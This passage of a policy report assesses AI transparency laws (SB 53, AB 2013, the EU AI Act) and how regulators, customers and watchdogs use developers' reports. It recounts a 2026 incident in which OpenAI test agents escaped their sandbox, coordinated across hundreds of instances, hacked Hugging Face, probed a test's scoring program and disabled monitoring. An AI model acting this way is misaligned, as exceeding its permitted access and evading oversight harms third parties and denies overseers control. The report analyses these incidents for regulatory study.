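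In California, the Office of Emergency Services (OES) probably has fewer documents to read. If five large developers each filed four summaries a year about risk from internal use, OES would receive 20, which a small team could study carefully. A lack of expertise may limit OES more than the number of documents. Shen and colleagues saw little knowledge of AI within the state government. However, they were writing about enforcement of AB 2013, and OES has since worked with outside experts on the state's November recommendations.

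OES will publish its first anonymised summary of incident reports from 1 January 2027. Until then, the public doesn't know how many incidents developers have reported, how quickly they reported them or whether officials asked any questions. Even then, a total of zero could mean either that there were no critical safety incidents or that developers failed to recognise or report them. Because the summary will be anonymous, readers won't be able to compare it with incidents in the news.

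### Business customers

The best available study of how companies and other professionals see AI reports is about a voluntary reporting framework, which the Group of Seven (G7) launched in February 2025 as part of its Hiroshima AI Process. Companies answer 39 questions about how they manage risk, and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, publishes the answers. One aim was to make companies' practices comparable.

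In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) studied the 24 reports filed by late November 2025, interviewed people involved and received 110 survey responses. They found the reports difficult to compare. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen companies described practices across the whole company, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Some companies wrote as developers of AI and others as users of it.

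Most answers were too general to verify. Companies described their policies without making clear which were in effect and which were only planned. Many said they tested their models for weaknesses, but few gave error rates or scores. Some large developers already under heavy public scrutiny gave less detail than smaller companies and linked to their own system cards and other documents. The developers may later change those linked pages.

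Part of the problem was that many questions asked whether a company did something, so the company could answer truthfully without explaining how. Legislators who require a "summary" of a risk assessment could likewise receive truthful reports that explain little.

About half of the survey respondents had heard of the framework but didn't know it in detail. Researchers were the largest group among those who gave their affiliation, and people who answer a survey about AI reporting probably follow the subject more closely than most. Ordinary business customers are probably less aware of the framework. Bogen and colleagues found that companies that deploy AI often thought the framework wasn't relevant to them, or didn't know that the reports could help them choose a supplier.

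The framework never made clear whom the reports were for, and companies said they were unsure what to cover. Bogen and colleagues list what a business customer would find useful, including test results, known limitations, evidence of outside audits and where the data came from. They mostly describe how customers could use this information and don't measure whether anyone has chosen a different model because of it.

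The companies that wrote the reports seem to have benefited more clearly. Preparing them helped some companies clarify who was responsible for what and find gaps in their policies. But these companies had volunteered, so they may have been more willing than others to act on what they found. Even among the 17 organisations that helped design the framework, fewer than half filed a report.

Reports required by law have some advantages over the Hiroshima ones. A transparency report under SB 53 covers a particular model, and the EU has a separate list of information developers must give business customers. A hospital chain comparing Larkfield with a competitor would at least have two documents on similar subjects. It still couldn't compare their hacking scores unless both companies disclosed how they ran the tests.

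EU companies that build their own AI systems on a model can also complain to the Commission if they suspect that its developer has broken the rules. According to Mondaq, a well-supported complaint could lead the AI Office to open an inquiry. The number of these complaints would measure readership better than the downloads that Liang and colleagues counted, because a company has to study a document before it can explain what is wrong with it.

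### Rights holders

To bring a claim, a copyright owner needs to show that a developer used a particular work. The European Commission intended the summaries to cover protected text and data, but most large developers' summaries are too general to show which works they used. The Dublin lab found in August that none of them mentioned the data sources then disputed in lawsuits over AI training. Reddit, for example, sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly copying its users' comments, and Anthropic's summary doesn't name the websites it collected data from.

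Like Company, a publisher, sued Google in Hungary over its use of news articles in the Gemini chatbot, and the case is before the EU's Court of Justice. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), issued on 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the court not to accept the questions about training. He considered them hypothetical because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained its Gemini models on Like Company's articles. He accepted the questions about the chatbot's answers, because Gemini had presumably used the articles to produce them. The court doesn't have to follow his advice.

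The publisher could see what the chatbot wrote, but not what was in its training data. A summary listing the websites Google had copied might have helped the publisher find out. The European Publishers Council's *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism's Expense* (2026) responded that publishers can't enforce their rights without information showing whether developers have used their work. The council represents companies that want to be paid for that use, but the opinion supports its point about evidence.

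A publisher that thinks a summary is inadequate also has few ways to force a better one. The Commission has an online tool for complaints about AI systems, but Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that it doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model providers, which include publishing the summaries. Those duties have a separate complaint channel, but it is for companies that build on the models. People who work with a developer can use the Commission's whistleblower tool, so an engineer could report a false summary more easily than a writer whose book was left out of it.

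Shen and colleagues explain that anyone who sues over AB 2013 under California's unfair competition law must have lost money because the developer failed to disclose something. Rights holders might not meet that requirement by showing that the developer trained on their work, and they couldn't collect the civil penalties. An author with good evidence would usually do better to sue for copyright infringement and ask the court to order the developer to hand over its records.

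The Commission has acknowledged problems in implementing the EU's copyright and summary duties, and in October 2026 it was consulting on possible changes. Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026) lists these changes, which include independent audits, duties to disclose evidence in court, and a presumption that a developer used protected content, which the developer could try to rebut. The Commission hasn't said which it prefers.

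### The public and its intermediaries

Few members of the public are likely to come across an EU summary by chance. Developers must publish it on their official website and wherever they distribute the model, according to Slaughter and May. But the Dublin researchers had to do a lot of manual searching, even though they knew exactly what they were looking for. They found OpenAI's summaries on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation, and came across Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's pages almost by accident.

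Consumers who do find the documents may not be able to act on them. AB 2013 was supposed to help people compare AI systems, but Shen and colleagues point out that most developers train on as much of the internet as they can get, so someone who wants to avoid models trained on copyrighted books may have no good alternative. Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosures for journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can explain them to everyone else.

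The AI Accountability Lab already turns hard-to-find documents into a table that anyone can sort by grade. The news outlet Euractiv has reported the lab's findings, and the lab says it is also discussing them with the AI Office. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an older rating, scores developers on how much they disclose about their models. Ten of its indicators concern data, such as the amount of data and whether it includes copyrighted or personal information. Shen and colleagues agree that the index makes developers easier to compare, but think it is unclear what a better score on each indicator is meant to achieve.

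Press coverage and website visits would show that a rating had reached people, but not whether it had changed developers' behaviour. On that, the Dublin lab's experience is discouraging so far. After its first assessment, the lab invited the four small developers to discuss their results, and only the Apertus team had replied when the researchers wrote their paper. The team accepted the criticisms and said it would take them into account in its next summary. The lab has since given the summary for Apertus v1.5 a B+ for transparency, down from an A for the original. Microsoft's document for Phi-4, which got a D and an F in January, had the same grades in December.

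## Cases from 2026 in which reports were tested

During 2026, a campaign group, state prosecutors and European officials challenged AI developers over what they had or hadn't reported. The campaign group compared OpenAI's promises with its system cards and found a gap, and the European officials noticed that documents were missing. But the year's best-known incident was discovered because the company under attack caught the intruders, and SB 53 didn't require the developer to report it. California then sued the developer under general laws much older than SB 53.

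### The Midas Project's allegations

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by not following its own safety framework. Both times, its evidence came mainly from documents OpenAI had published.

The first accusation that a developer had broken the law came in February 2026, about six weeks after it took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and rated it a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for classifying dangerous models. The framework called for special safeguards against a high-risk model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project alleged OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

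OpenAI replied that a model needed these safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no such ability. It had explained this condition in the model's system card, but it admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test of long-term independence and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led rankings for completing tasks without help. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, didn't think the framework was ambiguous.

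Outsiders can't settle this dispute by reading more closely, because it depends on a contested sentence and an ability that nobody can measure well. It also exposes a weakness in the law, because a promise doesn't restrict a developer much if the developer can clarify it in the same system card that is supposed to show whether it was kept.

The second accusation concerns the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May. OpenAI (2026) described it as explaining how the company's practices align with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. The company committed to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would give the model a tier from one to three for each risk, and the tier would determine the safeguards.

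The Midas Project found none of these tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The cards did contain assessments under the older Preparedness Framework, including a "critical" cybersecurity rating for Astra. But the Midas Project says that framework doesn't cover loss of control, the risk that OpenAI's agents had drawn attention to in July.

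OpenAI said it was confident it complied with SB 53. It called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices meet particular legal requirements.

This reply doesn't show whether OpenAI assessed the models for loss of control, as it had promised. If it did, SB 53 required it to summarise the assessments in its transparency reports. If it didn't, it seems to have broken its framework. OpenAI's best defence may be that it is bound by the Preparedness Framework rather than the newer document, but it would then have to explain why it told the public that the newer document showed how it complied with the law. The second allegation looks stronger than the first, because anyone can check whether a system card contains a tier.

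In February, the attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. No official finding on either allegation was public when the state sued OpenAI in November, and press accounts of the suit mention neither. Even if the Midas Project is right about all three models, the maximum penalty would be $3 million, assuming a court counts one violation per model. OpenAI could avoid the problem in future by removing the tiers from its framework. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Forlini that companies choose their own rules and the law only makes them follow those rules.

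The case shows that someone outside the company read the required documents closely enough to compare them. This required no special access, and neither did comparing X's moderation report with the European Commission's database.

### An attack below the reporting threshold

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers. California said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

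The reason lies in the definition of a critical safety incident, which has four parts:

| What counts under SB 53 | How the attack compares |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, and a person dies or is injured | No reported deaths or injuries |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, and a person dies or is injured | OpenAI lost control, but there were no reported deaths or injuries |
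| A catastrophic risk causes harm | A cyberattack without human oversight is the right kind of event, but it must contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the law as covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that have materialised. It leaves out the fourth part, which National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) includes and which is the hardest to rule out. This part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, except in a test designed to provoke such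 deception. The agents certainly got around OpenAI's controls, and the test was meant to measure their hacking ability, not to provoke deception. But an agent that escapes through a software flaw hasn't necessarily deceived anyone, and a prosecutor would also have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

The other documents SB 53 requires were also poorly suited to revealing the attack. OpenAI hadn't released one of the two models involved, so it didn't have to publish a transparency report on that model. OpenAI might have mentioned problems with the test environment in one of its confidential summaries of risk from internal use, but only California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) would know.

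Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down by itself, days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to KQED. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its technology was responsible, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, writes that OpenAI itself revealed the event. That is fair with regard to OpenAI's responsibility, but Hugging Face had already noticed the break-in. If the agents had chosen a target with weaker security, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out.

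### What METR's investigation added

The public learned the scale of the attack in stages. OpenAI's announcement concerned two models. In early August, its staff told a Las Vegas security conference that the models had worked together through message boards without human involvement, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

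METR then published an outsider's account on 26 August. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. These figures are consistent with OpenAI's announcement, since a company can run many agents on the same model.

METR also described the agents' apparent motive more precisely than early press reports, which suggested that the models were looking for information to help them cheat on an internal test. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, and less to be stealing the answers. A developer that only hid its answers better would therefore leave the main cause in place.

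METR would have needed OpenAI's records to trace the agents' messages and reasoning, so it couldn't be fully independent of the company. But the investigation was closer to verification than a review of a finished system card is, because METR was studying what the agents had done and Hugging Face had its own reasons to contradict a misleading account. California's lawyers cited a figure of about 700 agents in their complaint against OpenAI, which suggests they drew on the published reports.

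### Why OpenAI asked for a stronger law

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on 21 August 2026 its global affairs team asked California to strengthen the law. The team made the request in a LinkedIn post (also reported in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to better protect those models against circumvention of internal security.

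OpenAI proposed defining those incidents as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would fit that definition, but other unexpected behaviour might not. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. If the agents reached only public pages, the definition probably wouldn't cover those interactions.

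Governor Newsom's September order was potentially broader, since in it he asked state agencies how to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also concluded that California will need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. A wider definition of a reportable incident would help more here than the shorter reporting deadline the state's advisers recommended in November, because the deadline applies only to incidents that developers have to report.

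OpenAI said it wanted to raise safety and security standards across the industry. It also had a commercial reason to want the same rules for everyone. It had already spent heavily on stronger safeguards for training and testing, which it said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and competitors that hadn't done so could work faster.

Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new duties could also protect OpenAI from smaller rivals that can't afford the staff and monitoring. He accepted that the proposal might still be necessary. OpenAI similarly warned, when it opposed state rules in 2025, that large firms could absorb costs that new companies often couldn't. The objection would be weaker if the amendment applied only above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, which would exempt most start-ups.

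Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, drew a different lesson. He said Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. That bill would have required outside safety audits and a way to shut models down, and clarified developers' legal liability. An auditor might have spotted the weak test environment before July, but only if the audit had covered internal testing.

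### The subpoenas

On 3 August, within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, 15 state attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. The group, led by Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird, demanded answers and asked OpenAI to stop a narrow class of tests that prompt models to carry out advanced hacking until the company could satisfy them about safety.

Alabama followed with a subpoena whose demands included the name of everyone at OpenAI who had raised a safety concern, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. Those employees could be valuable witnesses because they might know of warnings that the company left out of its public account. But some may hesitate to raise a concern in writing if they think a prosecutor will later get their names.

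California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served his own subpoena around the end of September. The California Department of Justice described it as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI and its models. When Bonta cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, the company signed a binding agreement to maintain an internal committee that reviews each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report.

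OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information about the incident, but Bonta later alleged that it had provided very little. His complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, describes the response as "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, even a subpoena had not yet given the state much more than the public could already read.

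### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta sued on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. He made two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The first is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its development and testing, and allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that OpenAI's unsafe testing created a public nuisance, meaning harm to a community or a considerable number of people.

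Neither claim is brought under SB 53. A violation of SB 53 could in principle support the claim of unlawful business practices, since that claim can rest on a breach of another law, but no press account of the 31-page complaint mentions such a violation. Suing under older laws makes sense if the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Those laws also offer stronger remedies than a penalty. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

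He can seek penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, much less than SB 53 allows. If the court counted 80 incidents against each of the two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the total would be $400,000, though it might count violations differently. The requested orders probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta's office says it doesn't know how large the problem is because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions about the incidents (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*).

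Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical parts of OpenAI's own systems. If he can prove that OpenAI missed earlier signs of escapes, its assurances about strict controls will be much less credible.

Bonta relies partly on what OpenAI has published. The Associated Press reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. It also cites a November research report in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Bonta adds that the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He seems to be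 using these publications to argue that OpenAI knew about the danger and continued anyway.

As far as press accounts show, OpenAI published this material voluntarily. Candid reports can therefore be useful to a prosecutor even when no law requires them, but this also gives other developers a reason to publish less, since a company that had kept quiet about its monitoring failures would have given Bonta less to quote. Legislators could reduce this incentive by requiring every developer to disclose the same things. However, Bonta's claim of misleading statements depends on a contrast between OpenAI's assurances and its conduct, so a developer that described its weaknesses accurately from the start would be harder to sue for deception.

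OpenAI disputes that it has been secretive. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that since the attack it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and fix the problem, including by publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening safeguards and notifying the organisations affected. He also said the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has found. Constantin reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes in the days after OpenAI's announcement. In September, Bonta said he was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

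The court hasn't ruled on any of the allegations. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the one that may be most relevant to required reports, "misleading statements to consumers and the public". If the state wins on it, developers will have to worry about misleading safety claims under a general law as well as under SB 53.

### Information requests in Europe

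The European Commission sent its first set of formal requests in late August over missing training-data summaries. Officials could identify the gaps without a leak or anyone being harmed, by comparing the developers they knew about with the summaries they could find, much as the researchers in Dublin had done.

The reason for the second set of requests, on security, outside evaluation and monitoring, is less clear. The attack on Hugging Face made all three subjects urgent, but the Commission had gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and might have asked the same questions anyway. These requests are closer to a test of what developers report, because officials can compare the answers with a signatory's safety framework and Model Report.

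The Commission was still reviewing the replies in October. Its position is stronger than Bonta's in that it can fine a provider for an incomplete answer to a formal request, while Bonta has complained to a court that OpenAI's answers were inadequate.

### How far these cases can be generalised

People examined these reports because something had gone wrong or looked wrong, so the cases can't show how many ordinary reports are false. Suppose developers file 100 reports, and investigators examine the five most suspicious and find three false and two accurate. The rate among the five is 60%, but nobody has checked the other 95, so the rate across all 100 could be anywhere from 3% to 98%. Estimating it would require checking a random sample of the reports.

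The Californian cases all concern OpenAI. It may have weaker safeguards than its competitors, or it may just attract more attention and publish more material for critics to use. Its agents also happened to attack a company that detected the attack.

Reporters haven't credited a whistleblower with starting any of these cases, but that is weak evidence that employees stayed silent. An employee may have confidentially contacted Attorney General Bonta's office, which has publicly asked for tips.

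Routine use of reports is even harder to see. For example, an official at OES might read a summary of internal risks, call the developer and persuade it to improve a test environment. This could prevent an attack, but neither the summary nor the call would become public.

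## Design features that affect whether a report is used

Legislators can't make people read a report, but they can decide where it appears, how detailed it is, whether every company uses the same form and who has to respond to it. The best evidence, which comes from restaurants, is about where a report appears. There is less evidence on the other features, so much of the advice about AI reports rests on judgement.

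### Restaurant grades at the door

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window. Inspectors had been visiting restaurants for years, so the main change was that diners could see the result before they walked in.

Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined the county's inspection records with restaurants' sales tax data and with hospital admissions across California. Before the grade cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't depend on its inspection score. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. Jin and Leslie estimated that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5% and reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%.

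The hospital figure was important because scores could also have risen if inspectors had become more lenient. Fewer sick people suggested that the kitchens were cleaner. Writers who disagreed about mandated disclosure in general still described restaurant grading as a success, for example Fung, Graham and Weil on one side and Ben-Shahar and Schneider on the other.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, challenged the hospital result. They expanded the data from five years to 26 and found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before grading began. Admissions in Los Angeles peaked in 1994 and were already falling when the grade cards appeared. In the original study period, average admissions fell by about 17% after January 1998 both in Los Angeles and in the rest of Southern California, where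 no county had changed its grading policy, so this comparison shows no effect from grading. The original study had compared Los Angeles with all of California, much of which was not recovering from such an outbreak.

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the fall in Los Angeles still stands out compared with central and northern California. They accepted that it isn't significant compared with the rest of Southern California, but suggested that grading might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found no significant evidence of them. They ask in the title of their response, listed by Stanford RegLab under *Information Disclosure*, whether grading in one county could immediately have cut illness by 20% across the region. The outbreak seems the better explanation, since admissions started falling years before the cards were introduced.

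Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores, and nobody in this exchange overturned them. There is still good evidence that diners responded to the cards. Without the hospital result, though, it is hard to tell how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens and how much from inspectors scoring more generously.

### Grades that stop meaning anything

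Inspectors may give generous grades. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) examined more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten places and found that almost every restaurant in San Diego got an A. New York's grades varied more, but a restaurant's score in one year was a poor predictor of how clean it would be later. Ho thought New York's complicated criteria were partly to blame, because inspectors struggled to apply them consistently.

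Restaurant grading in New York also had a drawback that its supporters had overlooked. Restaurants disputed their grades, and the city moved inspectors away from the riskiest kitchens to resolve disputes at safer ones. Ho found no discernible reduction in illness in the city.

A safety grade for AI models could fail in the same ways. If nearly every model were rated "low risk", the rating wouldn't help a customer choose. If two evaluators tested the same model differently, its grade might depend mostly on which one tested it. A developer just below a cut-off would have a strong reason to demand a retest, and the few people able to test frontier models could spend their time on borderline cases.

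### Putting the result where people choose

A later study, Dai and Luca's *Digitizing Disclosure* (2018), separated the effect of where a score appears from the effect of having a score at all. They worked with San Francisco and the review site Yelp to show the city's hygiene scores on restaurants' Yelp pages. Purchase intentions fell by 12% for restaurants with low scores, relative to those with higher ones. Adding a prominent alert to the worst restaurants' pages reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received an alert became less likely to get a second one. The result suggests that people respond to official information when they don't have to look for it, although purchase intentions aren't the same as meals sold.

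A hospital chain choosing an AI model might compare models in a cloud company's catalogue or ask suppliers to fill in a purchasing form. Those are the places where a safety result could affect its choice. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, recommend publishing reports wherever companies distribute a model, as well as on the developer's website.

Timing is harder to get right for AI than for restaurants. SB 53 requires developers to publish at release, but a hospital may choose its model eight months later, after several updates, so someone would have to keep every copy of the result current. Putting results where customers will see them also spreads errors faster. Larkfield's score of 11 out of 60 would mislead more customers beside a "buy" button than it does deep inside a 180-page system card.

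### One score or all the details

One argument for keeping reports short is that too much information can overwhelm readers. Shen and colleagues cite the example of US home buyers, who could face 50 different federal disclosure forms that overwhelmed them without protecting them from predatory lenders.

Food labels show that a short, familiar format isn't enough by itself. Two federal agencies define food claims differently, and a former head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) complained that lobbying and compromise had made the labels confusing. The FDA won only two court injunctions against misleading labels between 1998 and 2008. Shen and colleagues cite Mexico, which puts warnings on the front of packages and appears to enforce its rules more strictly, as a sign that labelling can work better. But most of their evidence concerns whether labels are accurate, so it doesn't establish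 how long a label should be.

For an AI safety report, the danger of a single score is that it averages away the risk a particular reader cares about. In this invented comparison, a higher score means a safer model:

| Developer | Hacking | Biological weapons | Loss of control | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield | 30 | 90 | 90 | 70 |
| Ashdown | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

A hospital that plans to let a model work unsupervised on its network should probably prefer Ashdown's, but it can't tell that from the average score. Publishing the lowest score instead would solve this, but a developer could then raise its rating by dropping the test it did worst on, so the law would need to specify which tests to run.

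Ho recommends giving the public a simple grade while releasing the full inspection database in a machine-readable format, so that intermediaries can build better summaries. He also argues for simpler inspections, because a grade can't be more consistent than the inspections it is based on. The equivalent for AI would be a system card that opens with a few results and comes with a data file covering every test. A developer might need to withhold the most dangerous exercises from that file, but could still include their scores, time limits and number of attempts.

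### A common format

Social networks have published reports without a shared format for more than a decade. Google published its first transparency report in 2010, covering governments' requests for data and requests to remove content. By 2021, 88 technology companies had published such reports. Bommasani and colleagues found that companies still chose much of what to measure and how, so readers couldn't easily compare the reports. New voluntary reporting declined steeply after 2021.

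The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report specific figures. In the first round of reports, X disclosed that it had more than 2,000 moderators whose main language was English, but no more than two each for Dutch, Italian and Polish. An EU official or a journalist could see the problem immediately from these figures, but not from a statement that X moderated content "in many languages".

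The DSA Transparency Database extends this approach to individual moderation decisions, which platforms must explain in a common format. Zornetta used the database to check X's moderation report without any access to the company. But a common format doesn't guarantee that terms are used consistently. A company might count a decision as automated in one document but, because a moderator glanced at it, as human in another. Outsiders would see a contradiction without knowing its cause.

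Financial regulators have gone further in making reports readable by software. The US Securities and Exchange Commission requires mutual funds to file machine-readable summaries of their risks and returns. If AI reports were in that form, a researcher could list every model that exceeded its developer's hacking threshold without opening any system cards. Illinois will require machine-readable summaries of risk assessments, but the act lets developers test in different ways, so the scores that software collects may not be comparable.

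Bommasani and colleagues proposed a standard report for foundation models, the large models on which companies build other products. It has 100 items, covering the resources used to build a model, the model itself and its use after release. They based the design on six principles:

- one predictable place to find the information
- a fixed structure
- enough context for different readers
- contents that someone other than the developer has chosen
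- the same items for every developer
- an explanation of how the developer calculated each figure

The proposal is more detailed than most official rules at the time. Of its 100 items, 57 appeared in none of the six government policies that Bommasani and colleagues examined in early 2024. When they compiled a sample report from the best existing disclosures, they had to draw on nine developers to fill 82 items, and no major developer had disclosed the other 18.

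They explain the need for the last principle with MMLU, a test of language models' general knowledge. When Google compared its Gemini model with GPT-4 on this test, it gave Gemini 32 examples and asked it to reason step by step, but GPT-4's score came from a simpler method with five examples. Researchers have also found that the ranking of models can change depending on the software used to run the test. A form with only one box for "MMLU score" would have hidden both problems.

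The main drawback of a fixed form is that companies have to build systems to produce the figures, and some critics of social media reporting worry that this takes money from fixing the problems. A fixed form can also become outdated, which matters more for AI than for restaurant kitchens. Regulators could keep the general fields stable, such as the model version and time limit, and update the list of tests each year.

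### A reader with the power to respond

Someone should also be responsible for reading the report. Shen and colleagues recommend giving one agency primary responsibility and enough money to do the job, and setting penalties that match the seriousness of a violation. California's data-broker registry shows the benefit of a clear assignment. The state's privacy agency runs it and has taken action against brokers that failed to register and pay the fee. However, checking whether a company filed is easier than judging a safety test.

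The person named to read a report also needs a decision to make. For example, a purchasing officer might have to confirm that a model's hacking result is acceptable for the intended use, or an official might have to ask the developer for its test logs within ten days if a score crosses a threshold. These proposals are untested and could become a formality, but they would at least create a record of whether anyone had responded.

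Competitors also have a commercial reason to look for mistakes in each other's reports. US federal law lets companies sue competitors over deceptive claims about products, while consumers have no federal right to sue over food labels. The juice company POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola under that law over a drink marketed as containing pomegranate. Shen and colleagues suggest that an AI developer's competitors might similarly sue under California law over false statements about training data. However, competitors aren't neutral. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating POM's own health claims at about the same time.

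Intermediaries have sometimes changed what companies publish. According to Bommasani and colleagues, WordPress and Apple publicised their high scores in a privacy group's ratings, and Twitter redesigned its transparency report to follow a guide from two research organisations. This is stronger evidence that companies care about being rated on disclosure than that they treated their users better.

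Ho, Bommasani and Klyman all co-wrote the paper by Shen and colleagues, so the three papers' agreement on standard formats and intermediaries is less independent than it looks.

### Why developers may prefer to be vague

A well-designed form won't help if an honest answer is expensive, as it can be under AB 2013. Suppose a detailed summary of training data raises a developer's chance of losing a $50 million copyright case by two percentage points. The expected cost of that detail is $1 million. A vague summary would cost as much only if a court found 400 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $2,500 for each.

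The problem would shrink if courts decided that training on copyrighted work was lawful, because developers would have less to fear from being precise. But Shen and colleagues note that disclosure would then do little to protect authors.

Higher penalties would help only if the law also demanded specific answers. The EU can impose much larger fines, but its data template still lets developers describe some sources in broad terms. Legislators could instead stop people from using the summaries as evidence in court. That would defeat one of the most useful purposes of AB 2013's summaries, which is to help authors learn whether their work was used so that they can claim payment for it. The same protection would do less harm for near-miss reports, whose purpose is to prevent the next incident.

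An easier improvement is to make omissions visible. Bommasani and colleagues want developers that won't answer a question to keep the field in the report and explain why, whether the reason is cost, legal risk or competition. OpenAI did something similar for GPT-4 when it said it wouldn't disclose the model's size or training data. A marked omission is easier to count than a vague paragraph, and it alerts readers who would otherwise not notice that something was missing.

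### Public or confidential filing

Confidential filing is another way to encourage candour. Prosecutors can quote what a developer publishes, as California prosecutors did when they sued OpenAI. A company might tell an official about a failed safeguard if it didn't expect the disclosure to reach the news. Publishing some details, such as an unfixed security flaw, would also help attackers.

This argument is reasonable, but confidentiality doesn't guarantee honesty. Gujarat's auditors filed their reports in private, and many of their readings were still false. Confidentiality also keeps reports from the readers who seem to have mattered most in other industries. In Tomar's study, greenhouse-gas emissions fell significantly only after competitors could see the figures.

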